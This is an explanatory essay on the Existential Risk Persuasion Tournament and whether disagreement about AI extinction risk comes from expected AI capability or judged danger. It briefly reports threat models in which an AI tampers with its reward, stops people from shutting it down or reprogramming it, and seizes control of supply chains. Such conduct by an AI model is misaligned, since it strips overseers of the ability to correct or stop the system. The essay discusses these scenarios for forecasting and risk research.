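# Whether disagreement about AI extinction risk comes from disagreement about how powerful AI will be

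## The forecasts that disagree and how the question arose

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence ends humanity, either because people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves or because somebody uses such systems as a weapon. There are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, so the people who study it rely on judgment. Some put the chance by 2100 at about a quarter, others at about one in a thousand. A forecaster may give a low number because they think AI will not become powerful enough this century to threaten everybody, or because they expect extremely powerful AI but think humanity will survive it. How much of the disagreement comes from each reason has been an open question since 2022, and most of the data on it come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and studies how to improve them.

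### The tournament

Before 2022, most estimates came from individuals. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, by which he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a wider category than extinction. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, recalls that around 2021 he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks. They also found that writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The team spent about six months on definitions and gave participants about three pages on what an AI-caused catastrophe would be. These definitions matter because two people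 who seem to disagree about a probability may only have different events in mind.

FRI then ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. FRI's texts give different numbers for each group. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the results table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two figures must have been swapped, and the correct split is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts had a background in AI risk, and these are the "domain experts" on the AI questions.

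Participants in the tournament gave probabilities for two kinds of disaster by 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Extinction" meant the end of humanity or a fall in world population to below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

They did so over four stages, in which they revised their own forecasts and written reasons while working in teams. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments, and towards the end the teams read one another's summaries. Tetlock's research group announced on the recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that participants would compete on accuracy and on the persuasiveness of their reasons, and FRI paid prizes for good ones.

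FRI could use an ordinary scoring rule to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. This does not work for questions about 2100, because the payment would come too late to motivate anybody, and nobody could collect it if humanity were extinct. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, had argued for supplementing the usual scores with measures of how well forecasters predict one another, especially a method called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gives her own probability and predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will answer. The organisers can score that prediction against the others' actual answers as soon as the tournament closes. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at forecasting events. Hadshar reports some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but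 no conclusive evidence for long-range ones.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, was unsure whether the method helped. He thought it could discourage people from using evidence that is hard to put into words, and that it gave them a reason to think alike. But the sums of money were small enough that wanting to be right might have mattered more.

### What the two groups forecast

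The table gives each group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI-caused extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
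| AI-caused extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The domain experts' forecast for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their forecast for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. The ratio for extinction is much larger at earlier dates, about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, but both groups' forecasts for those dates are very small.

These figures are easy to confuse with the forecasts of extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those as 6% for the median domain expert and 1% for the median superforecaster. Karger himself, at one point in the interview, gave the 6% and the 1% as forecasts for AI. Still, the groups differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war.

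A number like 0.38% is hard to interpret because, as Karger acknowledges, researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in the tournament, since the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems reasonable, but nobody had tested it on the tournament's participants. The exact ratio of eight is less reliable than the broader finding that one group saw several times as much risk as the other.

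Neither group was a random sample of its kind. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. McCluskey, who dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning. The domain experts' 3% is best read as the view of people who had worked on AI risk and were willing to spend months on a tournament about it. It may not match the view of AI researchers in general.

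Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict others' answers. Within both groups, the people who scored best tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for domain experts, less than three times as high. This is weak evidence that the more skilful forecasters nearly agree on a low number, because the top fifth included only five domain experts. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members had discussed forecasts with one another at length.

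Participants who gave a low probability still took the risk from AI seriously. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Months of argument

Discussion hardly brought the two sides closer, though the organisers had hoped it would. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even with money on offer for persuading others. McCluskey saw some convergence on AI risk between domain experts and superforecasters in the results, but also noted that the superforecasters had grown more sceptical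 over the same period, which moved them away from the experts.

Ideal reasoners, on learning that equally well-informed people had reached a very different number, would treat that as evidence and shift towards it. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not live to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how much long-run AI risk other people would predict.

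Participants also offered simpler, practical explanations. One, commenting on FRI's announcement, doubted that written comment threads could handle such a complex subject and had wanted to set up calls. McCluskey thought that the effort was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that discussion became much less useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few central points, such as the stage at which AI would become dangerous if its goals were not aligned with human ones. If he is right, the tournament shows less about the depth of the disagreement than the tournament's length suggests.

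According to Hadshar's summary, the teams' written arguments centered on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in the period in question and whether it would have any plausible means of killing everybody. Those who doubted it would have the means cited the logistics and the millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies that do not yet exist. A participant could reach a low forecast by doubting that advanced AI would arrive in that period, that it would have the means to kill everybody, or both.

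### McCluskey's guess

McCluskey wrote after the discussions that large disagreements remained about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and he guessed that "something like half" of this was due to disagreement about how powerful AI will be. His main reason was that many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype, but he did no calculation. He was also referring to AI's impact in general, not only to extinction. He could not have calculated the figure from the tournament's questions, because none asked how likely extinction would be if AI became powerful. FRI asked questions of that sort only in a survey after the tournament had ended.

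To see what "half" might mean, it helps to write the forecast out as a sum, and for that one needs the notion of conditional probability. The conditional probability of E given C, written P(E | C), is the probability of E on the assumption that C happens. Formally, as long as C is possible at all,

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C).

Let C be the event that AI reaches some stated level of ability by a stated year, and E the event that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Extinction must come either in a world where AI has reached that level or in one where it has not, and the two exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

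P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Rewriting both terms with the definition above gives

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

The risk of extinction equals the probability that AI reaches the stated capability, P(C), times the probability of extinction if it does, P(E | C), plus the probability that AI falls short of that capability times the probability of extinction in that case. P(C) reflects how capable a forecaster expects AI to be, and P(E | C) reflects how dangerous they think AI with that capability would be. The last term covers extinction caused by weaker AI, such as a system that helps someone build a pathogen.

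The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. Using it to compare two people requires asking both about the same level of AI ability and the same year. It applies to each person's own probabilities, but a group's medians may not satisfy it, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person.

Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben. Ada puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 4% and Ben puts it at 0.4%, a tenfold gap somewhat wider than the one in the tournament. To keep the sums short, suppose that both see no risk from AI below the stated level, so that the last term is zero. Their gap could then have arisen in either of these ways:

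| Source of the gap | Forecaster | P(C) | P(E given C) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability expectations | Ada | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Capability expectations | Ben | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Danger given capability | Ada | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Danger given capability | Ben | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the upper half of the table, Ben thinks powerful AI would be exactly as dangerous as Ada does, but he doubts that it will come. In the lower half, he is as confident as she is that it will come, but thinks it a tenth as dangerous. Ben's figure in the final column is the same in both halves, so that column alone can't show why he and Ada disagree. McCluskey guesses, in effect, that the real disagreement lies about midway between these two cases.

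The source of the disagreement matters because evidence about AI progress can settle a dispute over what AI will be able to do, but cannot by itself settle one over how dangerous such AI would be. Suppose AI reached the stated level tomorrow. If Ben had doubted that this would happen, he would now agree with Ada at 5%. If he had expected it, his forecast would rise from 0.4% to 0.5%, and he would be as far from her as before.

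## The view that forecasters expect different levels of AI power

One explanation of the gap is that many superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would come, and might have been as worried as the experts if they had expected it. McCluskey's guess of about half makes him a moderate supporter of the view. He gives his reasons in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), his account of taking part in the tournament.

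### Hype and the internet

McCluskey could easily see why many superforecasters dismissed the AI progress of 2022 as more hype. Headlines and academic reports for laypeople had overstated AI progress for 75 years, and AI had always seemed about 30 years away. McCluskey thought the AI industry had gone from decades of overstating its progress to understating it, which industries rarely do. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people saw the recent advances as hype, and he was unprepared to argue the point.

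McCluskey also had no good measure of AI progress to offer the forecasters. His impression was that the most general AI systems had gone from superseding under 1% of human cognition to about 10% within a decade, and that the growth was speeding up, but he could not support this with solid evidence. His one clear success was with a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the participant began to imagine that the problem might be solvable. But the participant probably had other doubts of the same kind that he never got around to describing. If many forecasters were like him, months of argument could leave their expectations about AI almost unchanged.

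Sceptics also cited technologies such as the internet, which had raised economic growth less than people predicted. This led them to presume that whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology tends to be wrong. This doubt is different from the suspicion of hype, which is that the technology will not do what its developers promise. The internet worked despite its smaller economic effects, so somebody who reasons from that example can expect both very capable AI and a fairly ordinary economy.

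### What the participants forecast

The tournament included several questions about how capable AI would become, and FRI asked more in a closing survey from November 2022 to February 2023. Participants in the survey did not discuss their answers and were not paid for accuracy. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the medians below. The number of people who answered is in brackets, given as a range where it varied between dates or percentiles.

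| Forecast | Source | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of "advanced AI" | Tournament | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Tournament | 1% (27–32) | 3% (12–15) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Tournament | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | Tournament | 74.8% (27–32) | 85% (12–15) | 87% (5) |
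| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | Tournament | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | Closing survey | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| AGI by 2070 | Closing survey | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Closing survey | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |

The tournament figures for growth cover only participants who also took the closing survey. The median among all experts who answered the question in the tournament was 19%.

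"Advanced AI" meant a single, publicly known system that could pass four tests. It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human. It also had to answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The date also depends on whether anyone chooses to build a system that can do all four. One team pointed out that a developer with a far superior system might have no interest in proving that it could win an old video game. McCluskey thought the question measured clear progress towards AI that could cause dramatic changes, but expected people to disagree about how much progress.

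Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who has written on the dangers of machine intelligence. In the questions named after him, AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists once he says it does or, if he makes no clear statement, once a panel of experts judges that he would say so. McCluskey thought this was close to a good question, but he was unsure how it would resolve if an AI catastrophe had killed all the relevant experts, or if experts had by then abandoned the concept of AGI as confused.

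The closing survey used a stricter definition of AGI, which required cheap AI systems that could completely replace human labour or power an equally profound transformation. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year, the same condition as in the growth question. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years. Because the comparison is with the best earlier year, a rebound from a slump would not count. McCluskey thought such growth was a good sign of whether something had increased human activity as dramatically as the Industrial Revolution did. However, this measure could miss a boom among digital minds, because the question counts only the human part of the economy.

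The groups differ most, in relative terms, on the questions about growth. Domain experts' probabilities were a little over twice as high as superforecasters' for AGI by 2050, as judged by Bostrom, about four times as high for transformative AI by 2070, and nine times as high for the tournament's question on 15% growth by 2100. (The ratio is also nine for the 2030 question, but both probabilities are small.) The survey's question on AGI, which concerns the replacement of all human labour, is an exception to this pattern, with the domain experts' figure only about one and a half times the superforecasters'.

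This pattern fits the argument from the internet better than it fits the suspicion of hype. The median superforecaster gave about a 75% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2100, and about a 3% chance that the world economy would have a year of 15% growth by then. The two medians may come from different people, but they are so far apart that many superforecasters must have expected AGI without explosive economic growth.

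An expected shortage of computing power does not explain the superforecasters' low figure for transformative AI either. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had built a model called "biological anchors" to estimate when somebody will be able to afford the computation to train AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. FRI replaced some of her inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts but kept her estimate of the computation required. The model then gave a probability of about 20% that this computation would be affordable by 2050, compared with 46% in Cotra's 2020 version, so the superforecasters expected slower progress in computing than she did. But the probability by 2070 was about 35%, roughly nine times the 3.8% they gave when FRI asked them directly about transformative AI by that year. The comparison is loose, because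 the two definitions of transformative AI differ and the superforecasters had not endorsed Cotra's model, but it suggests that most of them doubted that enough computing power would bring about a transformation.

The growth figures are the best evidence that the gap comes from different expectations about capability. Suppose that C in the earlier formula is the arrival of AI that can produce 15% growth, that weaker AI poses no risk, and that the two groups agree on how dangerous AI this powerful would be. A fourfold difference in P(C), as in the survey's answers on transformative AI, would then produce a fourfold difference in the extinction forecasts, a large part of the eightfold gap in the tournament. The ninefold difference in the tournament's growth forecasts would account for all of it.

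### Would advanced AI arrive in time?

The teams' written summaries show that at least some participants gave low risk forecasts because they expected AI's abilities to be limited. On the extinction question, one team's argument for a low forecast was that a catastrophe on such a scale would probably require AGI, which many experts did not believe current methods could produce. Another team reported that its optimists were less certain than its pessimists that AI would develop quickly, and questioned whether it would reach AGI at all. Participants with higher forecasts for an AI catastrophe pointed to the rapid progress of the previous decade or more. The summaries do not include how many people held each argument or how much it affected their forecasts.

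Much of the argument about timing concerned the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained with more data and computing power will be enough to reach AGI without another theoretical breakthrough. Its supporters cited the impressive language models of the time and recent milestones reached earlier than expected. Others replied that earlier approaches to machine learning had also advanced dramatically before reaching their limits. They argued that growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and that nobody can tell during that early phase when it will end.

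Participants also disagreed about whether skill at separate tasks would add up to general ability. Some pointed out that Gato, a single DeepMind system, could already handle a diverse set of tasks. Sceptics thought that the best systems were still highly specialised and that an adversarial Turing test would show this. They expected the last part of the problem to be by far the hardest, as with driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. They also noted that most human behaviour has never been digitised, so most problems would have no training data.

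Forecasters also made arguments about money and politics. One team drew on an estimate that spending on the largest training runs could keep growing at its recent rate only until about 2023 or 2024. War might interrupt research, or it might start an arms race that sped it up. Governments might pass laws to slow AI down if people grew afraid of it, and hostile states, criminals or protesters might sabotage AI systems.

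None of this settled the date, so participants also looked to other forecasters. Those who expected AI early noted that Cotra had moved her own dates earlier, and that the median date for a weak form of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had moved six years earlier during 2022. Those who expected it late pointed to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions and suspected that Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic about technology. One team thought the main difference was that some members projected from the models of the past year or two, while others looked back on some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. This explanation, which comes from a written team summary rather than one participant's memory, is close to McCluskey's own.

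### Near-agreement on AGI by 2100

The view fits poorly with the forecasts for 2100. The domain experts' forecast of extinction by then is eight times the superforecasters'. But the groups nearly agree on whether Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by then, with the superforecasters at 75% and the domain experts at 87%. If C is AGI in that sense, the difference in P(C) alone would make the domain experts' extinction forecast only about 1.2 times the superforecasters'.

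The difference in when the two groups expect advanced AI gives this view only a little support. If AI arrives earlier, there are more years before 2100 in which it could cause a disaster. The domain experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, which leave 54 and 40 years. At a constant yearly risk, the domain experts would therefore expect a total risk about a third higher. Both groups were also very unsure of the date, with 90% ranges of 2029 to 2100 for the domain experts and 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters.

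A more promising argument is that AGI in Bostrom's sense is the wrong threshold, and that extinction becomes a serious possibility only with AI powerful enough to transform the economy. The groups do differ widely on that threshold. But a growth forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, what governments allow and which parts of the economy hold back the rest, as well as on what AI will be able to do. McCluskey thought that AI somewhat short of AGI could produce 15% growth. If he is right, superforecasters who expected AGI without such growth thought AI's abilities would change less, rather than underrating the abilities themselves. That expectation could also lead them to give a low probability of extinction given powerful AI. The growth figures therefore support the view only if "how powerful AI will be" includes its effects on the world.

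### Agreement about the near future

The organisers found little or no separation between the superforecasters and the experts on three questions about AI test scores in 2030, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects and the comprehension of long texts. They concluded that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period in which technical progress slows. Participants who were worried about AI and those who were sceptical also gave similar forecasts for the computing cost of the most expensive AI experiment by 2030. The worried participants expected $156 million and the sceptics $100 million. The domain experts lowered their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament. McCluskey's own forecast was $12 billion, so his answer to this question does not represent what either camp believed.

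These results count against only the simplest form of the hype story. McCluskey inferred that much of the disagreement was over whether rising scores reflect more general intelligence or only optimisation for narrow tasks. Two people can agree on every score for 2030 and still disagree widely about how powerful AI will be in 2060. The agreement on scores was also less complete than it looked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that domain experts gave two to three and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did to the results that AI later achieved.

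### Five respondents

The most serious weakness is how little data there is on how powerful domain experts expect AI to be. All participants had to answer the extinction question, and 27 domain experts did. Only five answered the questions on Bostrom and, among those who later took the survey, only five had answered the one on growth. Most of the experts behind the 3% forecast for extinction therefore didn't contribute to the 46% for AGI by 2050 or the 25% for growth. With so few people, one person's change of mind can move the result a lot. During the tournament, the spread of the domain experts' forecasts on the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by about 40%.

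When FRI repeated the growth question in the closing survey, 23 domain experts answered, and their median was 5%, compared with 25% in the tournament. The superforecasters' median hardly moved, from 2.75% to 3%, so the difference between the groups shrank from ninefold to less than twofold. The medians don't show whether the five experts who had chosen to answer in the tournament were unusually bullish or whether some of them changed their minds.

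The larger sample also has problems. The same 23 domain experts gave a median probability of 15% that transformative AI, defined as 15% growth, would arrive by 2070, but a median of only 5% that growth would reach 15% by 2100. A consistent forecaster could not give the second a lower probability, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake by a smaller margin, with 3.8% and 3%. Hadshar notes a similar discrepancy in the answers about AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Among all experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

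The domain experts gave powerful AI about one and a half to four times the probability that superforecasters did, depending on the survey question. This difference in capability expectations is compatible with McCluskey's "something like half". But only the growth forecasts of five people differ enough from the superforecasters' to explain an eightfold gap without any disagreement about danger.

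## The view that forecasters disagree about danger once AI is powerful

Both groups in the tournament thought that Bostrom would probably affirm AGI by 2100, so their disagreement may be mostly about what happens afterwards. Scott Alexander, who writes about forecasting and AI on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argued this when FRI published the results in 2023. He wrote that most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and mainly disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe. He allowed that an earlier arrival might raise the risk by leaving less time for work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. But he doubted that forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% were reasoning that way. Alexander's own estimate had been 33%, and he could easily have answered the superforecasters if they had simply failed to foresee AGI.

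The tournament's figures give him some support. The two groups gave similar forecasts of AGI by 2100, but their forecasts of extinction differed eightfold. If the only dangerous AI is AI that Bostrom would call AGI, the groups must differ by a factor of nearly seven on how likely such AI is to cause extinction. FRI's finding that the superforecasters were not mainly expecting another AI winter also supports him. In the passage that Alexander quotes, FRI added that views on AGI did seem to matter, since the median superforecaster's forecast of extinction rose to 1% when assuming AGI by 2070. But that is a third of the domain experts' forecast, which did not assume AGI.

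Some researchers expect AI to become very powerful but have little fear of it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long worked towards machines with human-level intelligence and expects researchers to build them eventually, though not by scaling up language models. Yet *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post that puts his probability of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%. Even if LeCun gave human-level AI only a 50% chance, that figure would imply a risk of under 2% if such AI were built. Field contrasts him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%. Different expectations about capability could not explain so large a gap between two people who both think human-level AI is likely.

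### What the participants argued about

Hadshar sorts the arguments in the teams' written summaries under six headings, four of which concern danger: whether AI would have the means to cause a disaster, whether it would have a motive to cause one, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would give it power.

One team thought the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is incredibly difficult. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would not see them as a threat, and would have no more reason to exterminate them than to exterminate raccoons. Participants also expected people to fight back. To do without humans, an AI would first have to gain control of chip supply chains, mines and robot factories, and several nuclear-armed states would probably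 attack it while it tried.

Others replied that an AI could kill people in remote places without looking for them. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers, and either change would kill people everywhere, including in the Sahara. It might also use self-replicating nanomachines or weapons that nobody has thought of, and it would only have to succeed once. Sceptics doubted that intelligence alone would be enough. Making a new pathogen also takes a lot of laboratory work, and they were unsure whether proteins designed by an AI could do much that existing proteins cannot.

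This exchange is partly about capability. An AI that can remake the atmosphere is far more powerful than one that can pass for a human in conversation, and forecasters who all expect "AGI" may be imagining very different systems.

Sceptics saw no reason for an AI to bear humanity ill will. They argued that an AI interested in human affairs would more likely want to control people than destroy them, because people are useful, and that if it wanted raw materials, there are far more of them in space. One team's AI expert replied that no ill will is needed. A system trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down, and a system that foresaw this could protect its reward only by stopping them. Another worry was that several AIs might fight one another for resources and harm humans in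 the process.

Participants also disagreed about whether developers could prevent such goals. The optimists noted that AI safety had become a popular field, that AI systems might help with the research or keep one another in check, and that forecasters tend to underrate defence when they have no past cases to go on. The pessimists thought safety research was falling behind. One of them cited a forecasting tournament on the platform Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. He acknowledged that this was an isolated data point, but few participants offered any data on the question.

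Participants with low forecasts also expected people to keep AI away from anything dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. They argued that nobody would put it in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear war involves delays that make very fast decisions useless, and a machine might misread a sensor. The other side pointed out that militaries are looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack. They might hand decisions to an AI believing it would make fewer mistakes than people, when it could make more. In civilian life, people would give AI control of important systems because it was efficient and convenient. Even a fairly limited system, well short of AGI, could contribute to a disaster if it were part of a nuclear chain of command, so some of the risk belongs to the last term of the earlier formula, which covers AI below the stated level.

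Finally, participants disagreed about whether society would respond in time. The optimists thought that regulation would develop if AI became a risk. One suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering them towards safer work. Others doubted that governments would act on such a strange threat when people already worry about car accidents and cancer, and when companies and states can profit from moving quickly. There might also be very little time to respond. If developers unexpectedly reached AGI by making a model four times larger, or if an AI began to improve itself, nobody would be prepared, and there might be few chances to correct a mistake.

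These last two disputes, about control and society's response, are the clearest examples of disagreement about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability. They concern militaries, companies and governments, and forecasters who agreed about everything AI will be able to do could still take opposite sides.

### Catastrophe and extinction

If the groups disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, their forecasts would be close together on catastrophe, which requires the deaths of only 10% of humanity, and far apart on extinction. The table compares the medians given earlier for the two thresholds. Since almost any extinction would also count as a catastrophe, dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives roughly the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction.

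| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts' forecast of catastrophe, as a multiple of superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Domain experts' forecast of extinction, as a multiple of superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe, domain experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Domain experts and superforecasters are further apart on extinction than on catastrophe at every date. Among the top fifth of reciprocal scorers, this is true for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030. In that subset, the domain experts' median for 2100 was 1.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe (3% against 1.82%) and 2.7 times for extinction.

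For 2100, however, the stricter threshold of extinction adds little to the disagreement. The domain experts thought an AI catastrophe about 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction as the superforecasters did, which explains only a small part of an eightfold gap. Most of the gap is in the forecasts of catastrophe, which don't depend on whether people in remote places like the Sahara would survive. The threshold matters much more for 2050. The superforecasters expected about one AI catastrophe in 25 by then to end in extinction, and the domain experts more than one in five. The superforecasters may have thought people would be good at surviving, or that AI in 2050 would be too weak to kill everyone.

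Alexander also concluded that the tournament's forecasters must see a good chance of AI killing many people but not everyone. Humans might win a war against AI, AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon, or it might defeat humanity and let the survivors live. He was comparing the tournament with Metaculus forecasts, and said he was eyeballing the numbers. He guessed that doubts about whether AGI would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could explain the lower forecasts of catastrophe without any greater optimism about alignment. That guess is in tension with his conclusion that the main disagreement was over danger, because it implies that expectations about capabilities beyond AGI still matter a good deal.

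### Another group of generalists

Comparing two groups of generalists removes some of the differences in training, social circles and knowledge of AI that separate domain experts from superforecasters. Samotsvety is a small forecasting team. Most of its members joined on the strength of their records on public forecasting platforms, and a few are superforecasters. In Samotsvety (2023), eight members gave an average probability of 81% that AGI would arrive by 2100, close to the 75% given by the tournament's superforecasters. But in Samotsvety (2022), eleven members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, almost twelve times the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe.

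The questions behind these numbers differ. Samotsvety's AGI had to pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed human with access to experts, while the tournament counted a system as AGI only if Bostrom approved. A takeover need not kill 10% of humanity within five years, or anyone at all. The 25% also assumes that no other catastrophe happens before the arrival of advanced AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation, which raises the figure somewhat. The two Samotsvety forecasts were made four months apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. This gap matters little, because the eleven members who gave the 25% also gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100, under a different definition, and that is still close to the superforecasters' figure.

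That definition, based on the replacement of human labour, allows a better comparison because FRI used essentially the same one in its closing survey.

| Forecast, with AGI as replacement of human labour | Samotsvety, 2022 | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI | 32% by 2042, 73% by 2100 | 13% by 2070 |
| Probability of disaster, assuming AGI by 2070 | 38% (existential catastrophe) | 1% (extinction by 2100) |

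The near-agreement about capability disappears between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2070 must lie between 32% and 73%, which is about two and a half to six times the superforecasters' 13%. But their forecasts of danger differ much more. Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe is 38 times the superforecasters' 1% for extinction, and about thirteen times the 3% they gave for extinction by 2200. Some of this difference comes from the wording, since an existential catastrophe includes outcomes that people survive, and Samotsvety's question set no deadline. The wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

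Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which it says made the group lean further towards effective altruism, so it is also not a random sample of good forecasters. The five members who had not been heavily involved in that movement before joining gave lower probabilities of disaster, 14% for a takeover and 23% for an existential catastrophe given AGI, although they thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did, at 77%. If expectations about capability determined forecasts of danger, these five should have been at least as worried as the others.

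Samotsvety forecasters' probabilities of AGI by 2100 ranged from 45% to 80%, while their probabilities of existential catastrophe, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, ranged from 4% to 98%. This is direct evidence that people with similar expectations about AI can differ widely about its danger. It comes from only eleven people, but it doesn't depend on comparing differently worded questions.

Most members had read or skimmed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power is an existential risk, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The member who organised the survey had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everybody gave at least a 5% chance that such AI would disempower humanity by 2070. Studying the argument may have worried them, or the people who joined may have been more worried to begin with.

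### Familiarity with the arguments

Field studied whether AI experts' familiarity with certain concepts was linked to their concern about AI. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their knowledge of several concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

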